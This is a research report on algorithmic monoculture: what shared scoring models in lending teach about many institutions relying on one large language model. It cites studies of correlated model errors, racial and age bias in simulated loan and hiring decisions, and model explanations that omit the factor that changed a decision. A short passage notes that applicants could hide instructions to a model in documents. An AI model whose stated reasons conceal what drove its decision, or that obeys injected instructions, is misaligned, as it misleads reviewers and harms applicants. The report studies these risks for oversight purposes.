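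Every system misjudges some qualified people. When many lenders use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, those people lose a large share of their opportunities at once. An arbitrary quirk in a formula doesn't justify a harm that serious. Passing the usual fairness tests doesn't solve the problem, because a model can make equal shares of errors in every racial group and still misjudge the same individuals each time they apply. Creel and Hellman therefore care more about making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, than about making each decision less arbitrary.

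*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much more often systems all fail the same people than they would by chance. It divides the share of people whom every system gets wrong by the share expected if the errors were independent. If three lenders each misjudge 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three should misjudge the same 0.1 percent. If all three actually misjudge the same 2 percent of applicants, the ratio is 20.

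The researchers tested this on 1,000 German credit records. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain size. The two models failed on the same people more often when trained on the same sample of records than when trained on separate ones. Their error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. This is only modest evidence about lending, because no bank refuses applicants by predicting the size of their loans. In census data, the overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, which fits Creel and Hellman's point about fairness tests. Building models on a shared general-purpose AI system gave mixed results.

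*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way that lenders who share data can end up refusing the same applicants. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances, such as people who have just returned from years of working abroad. A random sample of 1,000 past loans has a 37 percent chance of including no one from that group. If it includes no one, every model trained on it may reject the whole group, whatever the model's design. If three lenders each had their own sample of 1,000, the chance that all three samples would miss the group is 5 percent. The chance is the same if the lenders pool their 3,000 loans, so the amount of data matters more here than who holds it. But extra data helps only if it includes the missing group, and records of approved loans won't include it if lenders have always refused its members.

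### Is the number of loans fixed?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared algorithms need not exclude more people. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model above, so he knows the dangers. If 90 employers each have one job and 100 people apply, 10 people will go without a job, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An applicant the first employer passes over can be the next employer's top remaining choice. Bommasani and colleagues also accept that when places are limited, some people must be rejected everywhere.

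Sharing an algorithm may change who is excluded, but it is hard to say in general whether those excluded are more likely to belong to one social group. A single biased algorithm could shut out a whole group, but so could many unbiased ones, by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

They acknowledge that their argument fails if each employer hires everyone above a fixed score. More people would then get jobs under separate algorithms, because each person has more chances to pass. They object that this assumes the extra jobs exist. For lending, they suggest that the number of loans is roughly fixed, since lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

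That seems a poor fit for much of the lending market. A mortgage lender that sells its loans can approve every applicant who meets the buyer's rules. Approvals can also rise or fall sharply, as they did when Freddie Mac loosened its software's standards and when online lenders pulled back in March 2020. A lender with spare money can buy government bonds instead of lowering its cut-off. A small credit union with deposits to lend in one town is more like the employer with a job to fill.

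If lenders use cut-offs, separate models give more chances of approval both to creditworthy people and to people who would default. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20 percent of creditworthy applicants and approve 20 percent of those who would default, and everyone is willing to try all three. The last two rows of the table below assume that the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread.

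| Arrangement | Creditworthy applicants whom all three refuse | Future defaulters who get a loan |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 20% | 20% |
| Independent models, same cut-offs | 0.8% | 49% |
| Independent models, stricter cut-offs | 7% | 20% |
| One shared model that averages the three scores | 2% | 20% |

If lenders used independent models, they would see many more defaults and would probably tighten their cut-offs. Even then, only 7 percent of creditworthy applicants would be refused everywhere, compared with 20 percent under the shared model. The exclusion argument therefore has some force in lending, though much less than the second row suggests. It is weaker still if the separate models make similar mistakes, as Hedden and Raghavan expect.

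The last row gives Hedden and Raghavan's strongest defense of sharing. An ensemble, a single model that combines all the separate ones, has all their information for every decision. In their simulations of hiring, an ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But an ensemble is hard to build because each lender would have to hand over its data or its scores. An ensemble of loan officers would need every officer to read every file, which would remove the savings that made scoring attractive. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical, but they expect competition to help, since a lender can profit by finding good borrowers whom the shared model misses, as Upstart seems to have done.

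There is also evidence that separate screening can be wasteful. The Becker Friedman Institute describes research on car loans in which more competition was associated with higher prices where borrowers were risky. The researchers suggest that lenders could get better results at lower cost by developing screening together. One possible reason, shown in the second row of the table, is that each additional lender gives a bad applicant another chance to be approved.

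A trick that raises a credit score, such as paying to be added to a stranger's credit card, is worth more when every lender uses that score. With separate models, a trick may work at only one lender, while improving one's finances helps at all of them. But fooling one lender may be enough for a borrower who needs only one loan. Separate models also favor people with the time and money to make many applications. An ensemble that averaged three scores would be harder to fool than any one of them, because a trick that worked on only one score would move the average by a third as much.

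### Borrowers whom nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to be that a shared algorithm may stop learning. An algorithm that always picks what looks best never tests the alternatives, so a few unlucky early results can make it abandon a good option permanently. They modeled this as a series of people choosing between two options with unknown rewards. The group was more likely to end up misidentifying the better option when everyone could see all the earlier results than when it was split into separate groups that saw only their own results. They prove that this holds whenever the series is long enough.

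Lending fits this model well, because a lender that stops approving a type of borrower also stops getting evidence about them. Suppose 5 percent of recent immigrants would default, which makes them good customers. A lender tries 20 of them and gives up if 3 or more default, which happens by chance 7.5 percent of the time. If every lender relies on that one trial, that is also the chance that no recent immigrant can get a loan anywhere. If five lenders each run their own trial, the chance that all five give up is about 1 in 400,000. If they instead pool their trials and give up at the same default rate, 15 or more of 100 borrowers, the chance is about 1 in 7,000.

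Employers can't all hire the same favorite, so some have to try candidates further down the list. Even so, in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, separate algorithms learned more than an ordinary shared one, while an ensemble learned about as much as the separate ones. A lender with a cut-off doesn't have to try applicants below it, and can refuse the same people for years.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm can experiment deliberately, as search engines do when they show some results that look less promising. A small amount of randomness may be enough. In lending, the obstacle is getting lenders to share the losses. The test of 500 refused applicants described earlier lost $55,000. If 100 lenders shared a model and split the loans equally, each would lose only $550. But every lender would learn the result whether or not it took part, so each would prefer to let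 the others make the loans.

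## What carries over to a single AI system

Lenders that buy the same credit score share a formula that only estimates the chance of default. A large language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text, can follow written instructions in almost any field, so a bank, an employer and a hospital may all use the same one. The lessons of lending apply to such a model only where the conditions behind them still hold, and some of those conditions do not.

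### How much AI decides in late 2026

The best official evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Of those firms, 105 also answered detailed questions about AI agents, which can take actions. Of these 105, 80 percent had agents that supported human decisions, 46 percent had agents that acted within fixed rules, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving customer outcomes.

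By contrast, CIO Dive reports that a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found agents at 62 percent of financial firms, and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently, since an agent that acts within fixed rules could count as autonomous in one but not the other.

Companies' own accounts fit the British figures. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on a *Financial Times* article, says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* (Lu, 2026) argues from experience at Bank of China that governance requirements limit full automation in credit.

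American mortgage lenders are also adopting AI. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites an adoption rate of 38 percent for 2024 and reports that 63 percent of adopters relied on outside products for work such as reading documents, underwriting and scoring risk. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae have since required lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. The percentages cover AI of every kind, including ordinary scoring models, so they do not show how many loans a language model has decided.

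No single AI system yet decides loans across a whole market. But a system that only advises can still shape decisions, as happened when the Colombian loan committees learned to anticipate a score. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments and simulations.

### Accuracy without repayment records

Scorecards beat underwriters largely because analysts had fitted them to thousands of loans with known outcomes. Like a scorecard, a general language model earns no commission, but its developer did not train it mainly on repayment records.

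An early test in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gave a GPT model details of borrowers and their loans and asked whether each borrower would repay. The model scored 50.5 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. The prompt asked the model to act as the borrower, so a lender might get better results with a better prompt. *LendNova* (2026) notes that prompted language models often give inconsistent answers and inaccurate probabilities. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, reports that GPT models did worse than a standard machine-learning method at predicting corporate credit ratings when the task depended on numbers.

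Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) had better results with GPT-4 Turbo in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. The interest rates it recommended for real mortgages were close to what lenders had charged. The model's rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, even after the researchers accounted for the lenders' rates. But the test covered only loans that lenders had approved, so it can't show how well the model would have judged the people they refused.

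Newer language models are much more capable, and a lender can also ask one to build a conventional scoring model from its own loan records. The evidence from car loans would then apply to that scoring model. A lender that asks a language model to judge each applicant directly has less reason to expect the same gain, at least until it has compared the model's judgments with repayments.

Unlike a scorecard, a language model takes a prompt, and the wording of that prompt also affects its recommendations. Bowen and colleagues found that adding a few words changed which applicants a model recommended for approval. A lender therefore needs to test a new prompt as carefully as a new formula.

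### Mistakes that rival models share

If all lenders used one AI system with the same instructions, they would share nearly all its mistakes. Buying from different companies may not prevent this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that rival models often make the same mistakes.

The study used two large sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had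 different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide less protection against each other's mistakes.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

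The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models shared mistakes in judgment, because Spiro measured errors against what happened, which depends partly on chance. Two people who correctly give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss. On these questions, the human forecasters' combined predictions had a mean squared error of 0.084, and the models had errors between 0.16 and 0.18. If all of the human error was bad luck, subtracting that amount from the models' errors leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5. Averaging three models would then cut the typical error by about 18 percent, compared with 42 percent if their errors were independent.

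### Mortgage files with one detail changed

Experiments with mortgage applications show what a shared mistake might look like. Bowen and colleagues gave real applications to eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants did for the same approval rate. For the main model tested, the gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points among applicants with average scores and 13.3 points among those with low scores.

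Lenders may not use race, so the researchers also replaced it with names or cities that suggested it, and the gaps remained. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues found such instructions much less reliable. They took 8,373 applications that lenders had refused and gave each one to four models twice. One version kept the details of the original neighborhood, and the other replaced them with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the altered ones. Telling the models to avoid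 bias did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The four models were small and far weaker than today's leading systems. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. Still, one of the four showed almost no gap in refusals, so the choice of model can matter a lot.

The direction of bias can also vary. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports the pattern in its title from tests that included a $10,000 loan application. A lender can't assume that a model will repeat past patterns of discrimination, and it can't correct for bias by favoring one group. If most lenders used the same model, applicants would face the same bias at each of them.

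### Explanations that leave out the reason

Anyone can check a scorecard's decision by adding up the points. A language model can explain its decision, but the explanation may leave out what changed its answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this with seven models that approved loans, screened job applicants and decided university admissions. The researchers changed one detail at a time and looked for details that affected decisions but rarely appeared in the models' explanations.

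In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the explanation mentioned religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair of applications, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other.

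The reasons for a refusal also matter to applicants, because they show what to fix before applying again. When Agarwal and colleagues' models refused both versions of an application, they usually gave more reasons for the version from the minority neighborhood. Even the model with almost no gap in refusals did this. The models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly, although the lenders had seen more of each file.

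Researchers can test a language model in ways they could never test loan officers. Agarwal and colleagues ran 267,936 evaluations, while a loan officer would notice being given the same file repeatedly. Reviewers can learn more by changing the inputs and seeing how the decisions change than by reading the model's explanations. They still have to think of the right details to change, though Arcuschin and colleagues used other AI models to suggest some.

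### Reading what scorecards ignored

Scorecards lost soft information because they accepted only facts that fit a few fixed fields. But a language model can read an owner's business plan, a loan officer's notes or an interview transcript. *LLMs4All* describes research in which scores based on borrowers' written loan descriptions improved predictions of default.

This could solve part of the problem Stein described. An officer who believes a company president is honest could send head office a full interview instead of an unsupported opinion. If one system read every interview, a rating of 3 out of 5 would also be more likely to mean the same thing at every branch.

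The system would still miss anything that nobody recorded. If a hardware store owner treated suppliers well during a bad winter, someone has to write that down or think to ask about it. A borrower may also speak less freely to a bank that keeps a transcript. And a model that reads more of an applicant's words has more chances to penalize how the applicant writes. Arcuschin and colleagues found that details such as English proficiency and writing formality affected some decisions in their tests.

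### A model that borrowers can practice on

A fraudulent method spreads when many lenders use the same check, each attempt takes little effort, and lenders are slow to respond. A shared AI system clearly meets the first condition, and it may also make attempts easier. The European loan officers who re-entered debts needed the bank's own software, but a borrower with access to the same general model could test thousands of versions of an application. This practice would be less useful because the borrower would not know the lender's exact instructions.

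The sentence about religion shows that text with no bearing on repayment can affect a loan decision, at least by a few percentage points. Applicants might find more effective sentences by trial and error, or hide instructions to the model in a document (prompt injection). None of these experiments measured how often such tactics would work against a lender that also checked incomes and debts.

A shared system could also help catch fraud by comparing applications across lenders, and its supplier could fix a weakness for all of them at once. Confirming incomes with employers or tax authorities would still work, because persuasive text can't change a figure the lender gets directly from another source.

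### Every copy reads the same news

Credit models adapted slowly to sudden changes because they needed data on new defaults. A language model can use news immediately. In March 2020, a lender could have told one that restaurants were closing and asked it to reconsider applications from waiters. Khoei's finding that automated car loans got worse relative to manual ones therefore doesn't establish how a language model would perform.

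But a language model would have had no repayment data from the pandemic either, so it might have reacted too strongly or too weakly. If all lenders had used the same model, they might also have changed their lending at the same time. The online small-business lenders stopped lending at somewhat different times in March 2020, which gave some applicants a little longer to find a loan.

Human underwriters can also react in the same way as one another. No study in this report compares lenders using general AI with human underwriters during a real shock, so the claim that language models adapt better than scorecards is still only a reasonable guess.

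### Refusals in fields without a clear default

Employers that use AI can reject good applicants without finding out, as lenders did. They can also all reject the same ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent would have gotten none.

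Part of that difference is harmless or even useful. If every model ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. The simulation therefore shows that the models agree, but not how many of the people they all rejected deserved an interview.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) offers better evidence that some of the agreement comes from bias. The researchers tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers train a model that continues text to follow instructions. In each test, a model chose between two job applicants, and the researchers varied the name and age of one. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent after post-training.

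Much of that rise probably came from better judgment, because the models also became better at matching qualifications to jobs. But eight of the ten models became less favorable to older applicants, and post-trained models were 3.6 percent less likely overall to choose them. The share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across groups defined by race, sex and age. Bone and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on American employers, which found that discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers.

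A lender can eventually count defaults. An employer may never learn whether a rejected candidate would have done well, and its managers may disagree about how well the people it hired are doing. In medicine, a patient may recover without treatment or die despite the right treatment. Weaker feedback makes it harder to show that an AI system is more accurate and to notice when its accuracy changes.

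A general model can also carry a mistake from one field to another. If it treats informal writing as a sign of carelessness, the same person might be refused a loan, a job interview and a university place. Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned influences on decisions in all three fields, but they did not test whether the same people lost out in each. A credit score's mistakes usually matter most when someone wants credit, so lending offers little evidence about errors that spread this way.

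### What financial authorities think

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that shared technologies and suppliers are connecting financial companies more closely. It says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered how large numbers of agents responding to similar information could affect markets.

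A British parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened with AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations that include herding, in which many firms make the same move at once. *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (Crowdfund Insider, 2026) reports that a group of companies and regulators, including the Bank, will examine new uses of AI in credit assessment and the reliance on a few model suppliers.

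The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published a report by its scientific advisers in December 2025. The ESRB says the report examines 11 features of AI and finds that five might significantly amplify risks to the whole system. The five are concentration among suppliers, similar models, difficulty of monitoring, speed and excessive trust. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a note based on the report, also predicts substantial benefits from AI, including better risk management.

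The Financial Stability Board, which makes recommendations about the global financial system, has given supervisors a framework for tracking how companies adopt AI and where that may create risks, according to Think Insights. Such monitoring would help show whether companies that appear independent rely on the same supplier.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe, because companies will use the same data, act quickly and gain from doing what others do. According to World Commerce Review's *AI and stability*, AI systems may steady the market after a small shock by all keeping their investments, but after a large one they may all immediately sell or withdraw money.

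The published abstract of Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) allows for both outcomes, depending on the shock and the goals companies give their systems. The argument also fits trading and short-term funding better than approving car loans or mortgages, which take months or years to go bad. Lending can still stop quickly, though, as it did for online lenders in March 2020.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, Danielsson (2025) wants authorities to build their own AI expertise and systems, connect them to banks' systems, and set up emergency funding that starts automatically. The column also suggests that authorities buy critical AI functions from outside vendors. That could save time, but supervisors who bought from the banks' own suppliers might share the banks' blind spots. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, agrees that risks shift from single companies to the whole system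 as AI moves from recommending to acting, but warns regulators against rushing to write rules.

### Which safeguards still work

Human review helped most in lending when the reviewer knew something the model did not and had no incentive to approve bad loans. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's explanation is unlikely to notice a factor that affected the recommendation but is missing from the explanation. Lenders could instead ask reviewers to judge some original files before seeing the recommendation.

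People may also absorb a model's mistakes. Spiro looked for this among human forecasters after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear effect, but the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were unusually skilled, and busy staff might defer more to a model.

**Rival models.** A separately built model exposed the coding error at Moody's, and a second AI system could catch a similar fault. It would be less useful against a mistake in judgment that both systems share. A scorecard fitted to the lender's own loans may be a better check on a language model than another language model, because the scorecard is based on different evidence. Few companies are well placed to make such checks. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms in the British survey said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, while 81 percent relied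 mainly on suppliers' assurances.

**Staged rollout.** A lender can send a small, random share of applications to an AI system and compare the results with those of its usual method, as the car lender did. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) describes lessons from its AI testing schemes, including AI Live Testing. A gradual start can reveal software faults quickly, but most defaults take longer to appear. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, the lender may not learn how well the first version judged borrowers until several newer versions have replaced it. The lender could keep using the old version until the results arrive, if the supplier allows that.

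**Limits on volume.** In the earlier example of a lender with 40,000 loans, mistakes by 400 partly similar officers typically moved defaults about 900 away from the expected number, and one model's mistakes moved them by 1,200. If the officers and the model each decided half of the loans and their mistakes were unrelated, the typical difference would fall to about 750. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 910, which is about a quarter less than with the model alone but no better than with the officers alone.

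Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to share some human errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to go wrong on similar topics, although the comparison covered only five.

How lenders apply a limit matters too. If three lenders each sent a random half of their applications to the same AI system, it would assess one in eight people who applied to all three every time. If the lenders all used it for every small loan, it would assess everyone who wanted a small loan, wherever they applied. A limit also keeps some experienced underwriters at work. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that companies may be unable to turn off AI systems they depend on, and a lender that has dismissed its underwriters would have that problem.

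### Lending's lessons compared

In the table, "supported" means tests of language models point the same way as the lending evidence. "Altered" means an important condition has changed, and "untested" means direct evidence is missing.

| Lesson from lending | What changes with a single AI system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model can judge cases more accurately than people | A general model may have no training on the outcomes that matter | Altered |
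| A shared model makes many of the same mistakes at once | Models from different companies also share errors | Supported |
| Automation loses soft information | AI can read text and conversations, but only if someone records them | Altered |
| A successful trick can be repeated widely | Applicants may be able to practice on the same model | Untested |
| Models can fail after a sudden shock | AI can use the latest news, but many copies may react alike | Untested |
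| Wrong refusals stay hidden and can recur elsewhere | Hiring simulations find widespread shared rejections, partly linked to age bias | Supported in simulations |
| Human review can catch mistakes | Written explanations may omit what changed the decision | Altered |
| A second model can catch mistakes | It may catch coding faults but share errors of judgment | Altered |
| A staged rollout can limit harm | The supplier may replace the model before outcomes are known | Untested |
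| Limits on volume can reduce shared error | The benefit is smaller if people make the same mistakes as the model | Untested |
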